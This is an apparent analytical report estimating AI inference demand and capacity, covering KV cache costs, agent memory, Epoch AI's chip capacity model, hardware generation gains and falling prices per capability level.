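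Arya and colleagues estimated how much memory it would take to keep the cache of every open Deep Research session from its first call to its last. At the busiest moment the caches would fill 501.8 terabytes, the memory of about 6,300 H100 chips, but models would be working on each session for only 5.6% of the time its cache was held. Dropping caches after an idle hour would cut the total to 140.8 terabytes and raise the share of calls that need a full recomputation only from 4.07% to 4.53%. These sizes depend on the Llama 2 layout, and a compact design would shrink them considerably, though the benefit of the one-hour limit doesn't depend on the layout.

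Operators can also move caches to cheaper memory instead of recomputing them. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, loading 32,000 tokens of cache from a server's ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. They also ran 196 agent sessions at once on a server with Nvidia's B200 chips. The fast memory beside the processors supplied 73% of the input, and ordinary memory supplied nearly 20%. On a server with B300 chips, which have 50% more fast memory, the fast memory supplied 91% of the input with 384 sessions running.

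### Waiting for tools

Agents spend much of their time waiting. In the AgentX recordings, the median gap between calls was 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the gaps lasted more than a minute. In TraceLab, tools took up about 60% of the response time. Most tool calls finished in under a second, but the 4% that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85% of the waiting time. In five of the ten programs Chang and colleagues tested, tools and other software took at least as long as the model.

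While an agent waits for a tool, the chip can calculate for other users, so little processing capacity is wasted. But the server must either keep the agent's cache in memory or rebuild it later. Faster tools would therefore free some capacity. They would also let each agent make more calls per hour, which would raise demand at busy times even if every task used the same number of tokens.

Some tools need AI chips themselves. One program that Chang and colleagues tested does machine-learning research, running its own experiments on GPUs. Those experiments took 90% of the running time, and the machines they ran on accounted for over 99% of the estimated cost. Token counts don't include this compute. It is negligible for an agent that edits text files, but it could become large if AI companies use agents for more of their own research.

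### The cost of persistent memory

Persistent memory can carry over a short list of saved facts, passages retrieved from past sessions, the full history, or a summary written by a background job. All of these add text to the context, so the formula for agents also applies here.

Take a developer who returns the next day to the project in the 50-call example. Yesterday's session left 50,000 tokens of history after its opening, and today's will make another 50 calls. If the memory does not change how many calls the agent needs, the methods compare as follows:

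| Carried into today's session | Input tokens | Tokens processed anew | Average context per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,725,000 | 59,000 | 34,500 |
| Saved facts (1,000 tokens) | 1,775,000 | 60,000 | 35,500 |
| Retrieved passages (5,000 tokens) | 1,975,000 | 64,000 | 39,500 |
| Summary (1,000 tokens), with the job that writes it | 1,835,000 | 61,000 to 120,000 | 35,500 |
| Yesterday's full history | 4,225,000 | 109,000 | 84,500 |
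| Full history of five such sessions | 14,225,000 | 309,000 | 284,500 |

Using saved facts instead of resending yesterday's history cut the input by 58% and the new tokens by 45%. Compared with resending five sessions of history, it cut the input by 88%. These savings reduce demand only if people would otherwise have sent the whole history again. Someone who would otherwise have opened a blank session uses more tokens with memory, unless the memory shortens the work.

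**Saved facts** add very little to a long session. The 1,000 tokens in the table save at least as much compute as they use if they spare the agent one call out of 50. They would add proportionally much more to a short chat, about 70% to the average WildChat request and about 17% to the 6,000-token average that Epoch AI cites. Their position also matters, because the server can reuse cached work only up to the first token that differs. If the software puts the facts near the top and edits them during a session, the server has to process everything after the edit again.

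**Retrieval** software first splits old sessions into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then converts each new question the same way and copies the passages with the closest numbers into the context. This involves no decode, because an embedding model doesn't generate text. In the research agent that Chang and colleagues tested, the median session's lists totaled 7.4 megabytes, compared with up to 11 gigabytes of KV cache for a Claude Code session.

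Processing the retrieved passages can take much more compute than the search. If the agent in the example fetched a new set of 5,000 tokens before every call and put it ahead of the history, the server would have to process the history again each time. The new tokens would rise from 64,000 to almost 1.5 million. Adding the passages at the end of the context avoids this, but they then stay in the history, and the model has to attend to them when it processes every later token. Products built on retrieval can still have short contexts. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* lists a production document-retrieval system that averages 3,600 tokens per request, not far above the 1,000 to 2,300 of the chat services it covers. Context lengths may differ for products that retrieve from a user's past sessions.

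**Full histories** leave nothing out, but they use the most computing resources. With yesterday's history in the context, each token the model writes requires two and a half times as much cache reading. The server could avoid the extra prefill by keeping the KV cache overnight, but the cache for 60,000 tokens occupies about 20 gigabytes in the Llama 2 layout and about 2 gigabytes in Kimi K2.6's, compared with a few hundred kilobytes for the same tokens stored as text. Almost no cache in TraceLab remained after an idle hour, so when a developer reopens yesterday's session, the server will probably have to process all of it again.

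**Background summaries** shift compute to another time, because the job has to read the old session once. If it runs before the cache expires, it needs hardly any prefill. If it runs at night, after the cache has expired, it doubles the prefill for that session. Either way, the summary makes up for the compute it used if it replaces the full history in a single later session. But many sessions are never continued, and summarizing those wastes compute. Half of OpenRouter's accounts were active on three days or fewer. The waste may matter less to a provider with spare chips at night, because the job does not compete with customers at peak hours.

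Coding agents already replace a session's history with a short summary when the context nears the model's limit. Developers call this compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7. Among Deep Research sessions with more than one call, about 91% had at least one reduction in context, and the median reduction left less than a quarter of the previous context. Some of these reductions were probably switches between models rather than summaries.

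### Does memory shorten the work?

The table assumes that memory doesn't reduce the number of calls, which is probably too pessimistic for agents. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 30% of its steps searching the code and looking for the cause of the problem. An agent with good notes on the project could skip some of that. If 1,000 tokens of notes halved this exploration in the 50-call example, the agent would need 42 calls and 1.32 million input tokens, which is 23% fewer tokens than without memory.

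Some experimental evidence supports a saving of that size. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gave agents the same SWE-bench problems with different amounts of information. Replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task. Equivalently, the full specification reduced token use by about 23%. But the researchers wrote those specifications for the problem at hand. A memory system has to predict what will be useful later, and some of what it saves will be outdated or irrelevant.

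Removing too much from an agent's context can raise the cost of a task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. A summary that omits a detail the agent needs could have the same effect in the next session.

Agents can also avoid repeating searches by storing the results and reusing them across users. Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries in a production search agent recurred and accounted for 67.3% of all its searches. Storing the results removed 35.2% of the redundant searches in their test. This saves the cost and delay of searching, but the model still has to read each result, so it has little effect on how much AI chips are used.

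None of these studies compares a commercial memory feature with a blank session or a full history for the same users. Arya and colleagues mention systems such as MemGPT, Mem0 and Zep, which store information outside the context, but they measure only the context that reaches the model. No public data show how much of total demand comes from memory, because usage logs record a saved fact as part of the input and the published recordings leave out the text that would identify it.

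On deliberately high assumptions, with each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sending five requests a day and every request carrying 1,000 tokens of saved facts, memory would add 135 trillion tokens a month. That is 2% to 3% of the world total that Borri and colleagues estimate. If each request instead carried 5,000 tokens of retrieved passages, the share would be 10% to 14%. Agents use more tokens per request. An average developer's request in TraceLab requires prefill of about 60,000 tokens, as many as the saved facts in 60 chat requests, and cache reads of more than a million others.

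## Engineering models: how many tokens the world's chips can serve

An engineering model uses the number of chips sold, and how fast each one calculates and moves data, to estimate how many tokens they could produce. The most detailed public example is the capacity model that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Epoch estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The high figure is for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and the low figure is for requests with 128,000, which is close to the average for calls in GitHub Copilot's agent traffic.

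### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips. It assumed that they were all in racks of 72 (27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks) and that every rack served Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. It also assumed that each user had to receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly what customers of Kimi and GPT-5.5 were getting.

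Since the time for each stage is the longer of its arithmetic time and its data-transfer time, the capacity model has to estimate both. In prefill, the number of operations for each input token is:

**2 × active parameters + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × attention heads × layers**

The first term is multiplication by the model's weights. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which takes 64 billion operations. The rest is attention, which compares the token with all the tokens before it and grows with the context. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, multiplying by the weights takes a GB200 rack about 0.7 milliseconds per user, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond. Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does that once for the whole batch of users. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill speed for all but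 the smallest batches.

In decode, the rack has to fetch data again for every token it writes:

**bytes read per step = weights + users × cache per token × context length**

Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the batch. Each user's cache adds about half a millisecond. For a batch of *B* users, the times in milliseconds are:

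| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both stages | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

Elsewhere in the article, the decode arithmetic takes 0.3 milliseconds per user. Using that figure throughout would raise the rack's maximum output by about 15%. The decode arithmetic would take less time if Kimi K2.6 did not compress its stored keys and values. Compression shrinks the cache but requires three to four times as many attention operations for each token the model writes.

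The bottom row of the table matters because operators can run the two stages together. In a technique called chunked prefill, the server cuts the next batch's prompts into pieces and processes them during decode, when the arithmetic units are mostly idle. With perfect overlap, the cycle takes as long as the larger of the two totals. For 870 users that is 1.3 seconds, against 2.2 seconds if the rack finished prefill before it started decode. In practice the overlap is imperfect, because each user's attention calculation needs a separate cache and doesn't combine easily with the others. This limit matters more as prompts get longer, and Epoch AI allows for it in its results.

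Batching has a large effect on output. On these figures, a GB200 rack would generate about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding users only slows everyone's answers. A rack with few users leaves most of its capacity unused. By assuming full batches everywhere, Epoch AI in effect assumes that all the world's racks belong to operators with enough traffic to fill them.

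Speculative decoding produces more tokens from each reading of the weights and caches. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have produced. Epoch AI estimates a threefold gain for decode at a fixed batch size, and a 1.6- to 2-fold gain overall because prefill is no faster. The gain disappears once arithmetic is the limit, since checking several tokens takes more operations than producing one. For a full rack with 8,000-token prompts, the main effect is therefore that the rack reaches its maximum throughput with fewer users.

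### Calibration

Real servers are slower than their specifications suggest. To measure the gap, Epoch AI took 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on various Nvidia chips from InferenceX, a public collection of measurements by SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI then adjusted three numbers in the capacity model until its predictions of the wait for the first token and the time for each later one matched the measurements as closely as possible. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. The memory figure is so low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend passing data to each other, which the capacity model doesn't treat separately.

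Before the adjustment, the capacity model overestimated throughput in the test runs fivefold on average. The adjustment lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack by much less, from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000, because the overestimate was smaller in runs with high throughput. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, since even the largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

One measurement on a full rack suggests that the estimate is about right. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, lists 486,141 tokens a second for the model DeepSeek R1 on 72 GB200 chips. DeepSeek R1 is somewhat smaller than Kimi K2.6, and the test questions differ from Epoch AI's standard request, so the match supports little more than the estimate's order of magnitude.

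### Why long requests cut capacity

Epoch AI's results for all 48,000 racks are in the second column below. The other columns follow from them by division and multiplication.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens a second | Requests a second per rack | Input and output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | about 420 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 125 | about 160 billion |
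| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | about 10 | about 65 billion |

From the top row to the bottom, the input grows 16-fold while the output falls 40-fold. The prefill work done with the weights grows in proportion to the input, from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds per request at rated speed. Attention accounts for the rest. Its work grows 256-fold, from a fraction of a millisecond to tens of milliseconds, because there are 16 times as many tokens and the model compares each with 16 times as many others. Attention therefore goes from a minor part of prefill at 8,000 tokens to most of it at 128,000.

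Companies usually report input and output tokens together. By that count, capacity falls less than threefold across the table. Much of the drop in the headline figure occurs because long requests contain far more input for the same amount of output.

The bottom row's estimate is too low for agents. Epoch AI assumed that each request has no earlier conversation, so the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. Coding agents in daily work read more than 95% of their input from cache. If the whole prompt were already cached, the main load would be reading about 4.2 gigabytes of cache per user for each token written. At 30% of its rated memory speed, a GB200 rack could do that for about 850 users at 35 tokens a second each, even without speculative decoding. That is about 30,000 tokens a second, three times the average in Epoch AI's long-request case. Across all the racks, the total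 would be 1.4 billion tokens a second instead of 500 million.

### Could the chips serve every software engineer?

Epoch AI compared capacity with its estimate of how many tokens software engineers would need if the 14 million who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The 14 million figure comes from a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, in which 47% of developers used AI every day, applied to the world's roughly 30 million engineers. Averaged over the day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The low end assumes that Meta's total contains 25 input tokens for each output token, which gives about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The high end uses 25 million per employee per day, the amount Apple's $300 allowance buys from Kimi K2.6.

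The racks could serve even the top of that range if requests averaged 25,000 input tokens. If requests averaged 128,000, the racks could serve the bottom of the range but only an eighth of the top, so Epoch AI concluded that they would struggle to meet demand from coding agents at the longest contexts.

That conclusion depends on mismatched ratios. Both demand figures assume 25 input tokens per output token, while the capacity of 500 million a second assumes 128. If both used 128, Meta's total would include only about 180,000 output tokens per employee per day. At that rate, 14 million engineers would need about 30 million a second, or 6% of capacity. If the average price of an input token stayed the same, the Apple budget would buy about 7 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6, and the engineers would need 1.1 billion a second. That is about twice the capacity without caching but less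 than the 1.4 billion with it. So at the end of 2025, the racks could probably have served all these engineers at close to the heaviest use anyone had reported, provided they used caching, did nothing else and ran no model larger than Kimi K2.6.

### Spare capacity on paper

Epoch AI also compared its results with worldwide AI use, which Exponential View estimated at about 5 billion tokens a second. It found that the racks could generate that many output tokens at the two shorter request lengths. This test was stricter than necessary, since the 5 billion very likely includes input. With input counted on both sides, worldwide use would occupy only 3% to 8% of the racks, yet providers were rationing in the same months.

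Most of the discrepancy must come from the assumptions, probably above all the choice of model. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5, released the previous August, and well behind GPT-5.5. Output from GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as output from K2.6. If half of that price is profit and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, sells close to cost, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much computing to serve. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, so its weights alone require more than three times as much arithmetic as K2.6's. Quilici and colleagues put K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Fable 5.

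A model's design can affect speed even more than its size does. In the MLPerf results, the same 72 chips generated 486,141 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1 but only 15,462 with Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that uses all its parameters for every token. The Llama test also has longer inputs, so design explains only part of the 31-fold difference.

The capacity model also sets aside no chips for training, though AI companies use a large part of theirs to develop new models. It assumes that racks run at full load at all hours, while real demand peaks when customers are awake. It counts all chips sold, including some that did not yet have a building or a power connection. And it treats the world's chips as one pool, although a company can't serve its customers with a competitor's idle racks unless it rents them.

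These corrections multiply. If half the chips serve customers, average load is half the peak, and the typical token takes four times as much computing as one from Kimi K2.6, usable capacity falls 16-fold and the world's use takes up between 45% and 120% of it. Other corrections would lower that share. The racks hold only about 40% of the world's AI computing power in operations per second, caching greatly reduces the computing that agents need, and many of Google's search summaries presumably come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6.

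The errors on both sides are too large for the capacity model to show whether the world was short of compute in spring 2026. The model is more useful for estimating growth, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

### How fast capacity grows

In May, Epoch AI projected that the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips would grow 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data, 4.1-fold. Long requests depend more on bandwidth, so the capacity to serve them could grow faster for a while. But when Epoch AI ran the capacity model forward, it found minimal difference between short and long requests and settled on 3.4-fold a year for both.

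In November it published a second approach. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* then combined the index with chip sales and calculated that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

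A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the index as an estimate of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on how much cache the memory can hold, how fast the chip can read it, the links between chips, and whether the hardware can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Counting all AI chips sold up to each date, the total grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 that reflects uncertainty about sales.

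The assumed request is realistic for coding agents but a poor guide to short chats. In *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, SemiAnalysis gives an example of a typical late step in a session, which reads 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies substantially with what the agent does and which model it runs, so no single request can represent all agents.

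Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, accounts for most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6. According to the Russian report, these chips supplied about 73% of agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak operations per second. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, a late chip from the previous Hopper generation. Google's newest chip in the count, the TPU v7, supplied another 14% of agent capacity.

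The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with Kimi K3, a GB300 system delivered about half the throughput that Li's calculation predicted. If every kind of chip falls short by half, the growth rate is unaffected. But if only Blackwell chips fell short by half and older ones performed as predicted, agent capacity would have grown only about threefold. For the largest models, it seems more likely that older chips fall short by more, in which case the index understates growth. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips ran Kimi K3 poorly, in part because engineers had not tuned the software for them.

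### Why the growth figures differ

Separate figures for the chips in use and the chips added make the estimates of 3.4, 2.6 and 4.6 easier to reconcile. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the stock of chips in use in January 2026 was more than 15 million H100 equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. That stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The 3.4 that Epoch AI used in May fits that longer trend.

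Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock of computing power eventually grows at the same rate, because older chips become a negligible part of it. After two years of sales growing 2.5-fold a year, we would expect the stock's growth to slow from 3.3- or 3.4-fold to 2.6-fold.

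The same reasoning suggests that growth in agent capacity will slow. According to the Russian report, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. If additions over a full year keep growing 3.3-fold and no chips are retired, the stock's agent capacity will grow about 3.6-fold in the year to mid-2027. If growth in additions slows to 2.5-fold, the stock's capacity will grow about threefold. The old estimate of 3.4 is between these two figures, so it may be about right for agents in the coming year, though it was too low for the past one.

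Much of the past year's growth in agent capacity came from a one-time change of chip generation. Li calculates that moving from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 multiplied each chip's agent capacity by eight, while moving to the VR200, part of the Vera Rubin generation, multiplies it by about 2.2. To keep agent capacity growing at the old pace, Nvidia and its rivals would have to make and sell many more chips.

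The recent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July, and that the evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant. Shipments of Google's chips, by contrast, appear to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents.

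### Measurements with recorded agents

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, checks such calculations against real machines. According to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, including their reasoning, tool calls and growing contexts, and keeps every simulated agent active throughout the test. The tester adds agents until the system can no longer meet a set speed. At the slowest of three service levels, at least three-quarters of requests must get at least 30 output tokens a second, and 95% must start within 10 seconds.

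Nvidia reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests that average about 27,000 tokens and a simulated wait of about a second for each tool:

| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

If all 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's count performed as well as the GB300, they could run about 195 million such agents at once. For requests of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates 6 billion output tokens a second, enough for about 170 million users at 35 tokens a second each. The two methods differ too much to expect such close agreement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.6, which lowers the benchmark figure, while caching and pauses for tools raise it. Still, the benchmark gives no sign that Epoch AI's capacity model is wrong by a factor of ten at this request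 length.

On those numbers, each of the 14 million engineers could keep about 14 agents running day and night. But contexts in daily work are five to seven times longer than the benchmark's. If the number of agents per chip fell in proportion, each engineer could run two or three, before allowing for training, larger models or anyone who isn't an engineer. Developers who run several agents in parallel could use all of that capacity.

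The ratio of 41 between the GB300 and the H200 is five times what Li's index gives for the same pair. Memory is one reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, and Quilici and colleagues found that it leaves the H200 with too little memory beside the processor to serve many agents. The H200's cost per token was competitive with Blackwell's only when it served a few users. An old chip can therefore lose most of its value for large models while keeping its value for small ones. As agents move to larger models, some installed chips become uncompetitive for serving them, and a total in H100 equivalents would not include that loss.

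### Gains from one generation to the next

The speed users require changes the comparison even more. Nvidia (2026) reports provisional results for Vera Rubin from MLPerf Endpoints, a new version of the industry benchmark with long agent sessions. The median context in these sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. With Kimi K3 and at least 50 tokens a second for each user, 48 GB300 chips served 48 requests at a time and generated 2,210 tokens a second. A system of 32 Vera Rubin chips served 1,024 requests at a time and generated 41,414 tokens a second. The Vera Rubin system generated 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per chip.

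Li estimates a 2.2-fold gain per chip for the same change of generation. Nvidia's results don't contradict this, because Nvidia chose a speed at which the GB300 system could handle only one request per chip, and so got almost no benefit from batching, while Vera Rubin could still handle many. When both systems handled the same number of requests, Vera Rubin was three to five times faster across the three models Nvidia tested. If customers insist on fast answers from very large models, useful capacity will grow faster than Li's index suggests. The new generation will matter less if they accept slow answers, for example from agents that work overnight, because operators can then fill their older chips with large batches.

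Claims about cost vary for the same reasons. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats Nvidia's figure of up to 35 times lower cost per token for the GB300 than for Hopper chips, at the fast response speeds where the advantage is largest. Quilici and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.5 397B and measured 12 times as much performance per dollar on the B300 as on the H100. The B300 is a Blackwell chip that operators can install without a full rack. Both figures far exceed the growth in operations per second per chip, and both include gains from newer software and four-bit arithmetic.

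Gains within the Blackwell generation are small. Quilici and colleagues found the B200 and B300 quite similar in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4, apart from the extra throughput that the B300's larger memory allows. Nvidia claims up to 1.5 times lower cost for the GB300 than the GB200 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. In the older MLPerf tests, a GB300 chip generated 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as a GB200, although its rated four-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast. On MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat the more expensive racks on cost, because the software that routes requests to the right chips became a bottleneck in the racks.

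Software updates can also make a chip faster after it is installed. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar in some of Quilici and colleagues' tests until 21 August 2026, when improvements to the serving software put the B200 ahead. IT-Online reports that Nvidia's software updates made the GB200 up to five times faster within four months on work that needs quick responses. According to analyst Steve McDowell, cited in Nutanix's *measuring ai performance shifts to api*, the GB300's throughput per chip in a reasoning test rose 2.77-fold in six months, almost entirely through software. That gain is larger than a full year's 2.6-fold growth in the world's 8-bit computing power, but it comes from one benchmark on a new chip, for which the easiest improvements are still available.

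## Efficiency measurements: how fast the compute for a given ability falls

Better software also reduces the work chips have to do. A small model released today can often match a large one from a year or two ago. Outsiders cannot observe how much compute this saves, so most researchers track the price of reaching a fixed level of ability. Recent studies that follow the cheapest model at that level estimate that the price falls roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. The one study that tries to separate the causes attributes about a threefold fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

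### Following the price of a fixed score

The usual method starts from a benchmark score, such as the 33% that GPT-4 got on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. The researcher goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those prices gives the yearly rate of decline.

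In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for $0.50 a year later, and Microsoft's small Phi 4 did so for $0.12 in December 2024. The price of that score therefore fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. The line fitted to the data falls faster, at 40-fold a year, because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

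Epoch AI repeated the exercise for several scores on each of six benchmarks and found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The price fell slowest for coding at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo and fastest for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. The fastest rate is based on only four models released within seven months. The price fell 63-fold over those months, and the 900-fold figure extrapolates the fitted trend to a full year.

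The choice of period explains much of the spread. When Epoch AI dropped models released before 2024, the median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. The study also left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens per answer and so look misleadingly cheap per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) called the earlier result less than ideal evidence, partly for this reason and partly because developers may have trained models for the tests. It estimated the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

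### Later estimates

In September, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) replaced the old Epoch AI estimate with a new one, that the price of a given score falls 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price includes the full cost of answering a question, including the tokens spent on reasoning. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) adds that the decline slows from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a score is first reached to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later.

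The fall in their example is much steeper than the average. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later at $0.0004, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the score is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but that is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April, which would make the fall faster still.

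Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of models that were state of the art in 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by December 2025. That is between 11- and 32-fold a year, depending on when in 2023 the count starts.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. For the cheapest models at each level of performance, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the three to an agent's work, the estimate is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it comes from 13 data points and its 90% range runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise.

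*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a single-author study from the University of Oxford, gives a much lower figure. It estimates that list prices at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale of capability and estimated month-to-month price changes with capability held constant, a method statistical agencies use for computers. Existing models hardly got cheaper, so nearly all of the decline came in steps when new models entered the market.

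| Study | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2023 to December 2025 | Tokens from models of 2023's top ability | 11- to 32-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test on the cheapest models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to mid-2026 | A whole test on the cheapest model | 13-fold |
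| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, across all benchmarked models | 1.7-fold |

The gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold exists mostly because the studies measure different things. Roodman's figure describes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears. Zhu's describes the whole price list, including models a careful buyer would avoid. Real customers fall somewhere between the two. They don't switch constantly, as Pplware notes, so they save less than Roodman's buyer. The world's compute needs depend more on the models people use than on the cheapest ones they could use.

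Zhu also found no fall in prices between January and July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a 17% decline. Efficiency may have kept improving during that time. H100 rents were rising early in the year, and sellers who couldn't meet demand had little reason to pass on savings, so list prices are an especially poor guide to compute during a shortage.

### From price to compute

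A price can fall because hardware gets cheaper, because sellers accept thinner margins, or because the same ability takes less computation. Only the last reduces the compute needed for a task.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the three by looking at open-weight models, since competition to serve them should keep their prices close to cost. A faster price fall among closed models then suggests shrinking margins. After removing the effect of cheaper chips from the open-weight trend, what remains is an estimate of algorithmic progress. Their published rates give this split:

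| Fall per year | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition and margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The close agreement in the bottom row is partly luck, because the 90% ranges are wide (1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME). The figures also cover only the cheapest models at each level. Among all open-weight models, the cost of GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware. The hardware adjustment looks slightly too large, because it treats a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. With the correct factor of 1.3, the algorithmic share would be about 3.6-fold on both tests.

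Competition is hard to measure because it comes in bursts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and attributes the faster decline that followed to a price war started by the Chinese company DeepSeek and to the launch of GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini came out in July, so it can't have caused a break in May. The paper also estimates that technical change raised the best achievable performance about fourfold during 2024, in line with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

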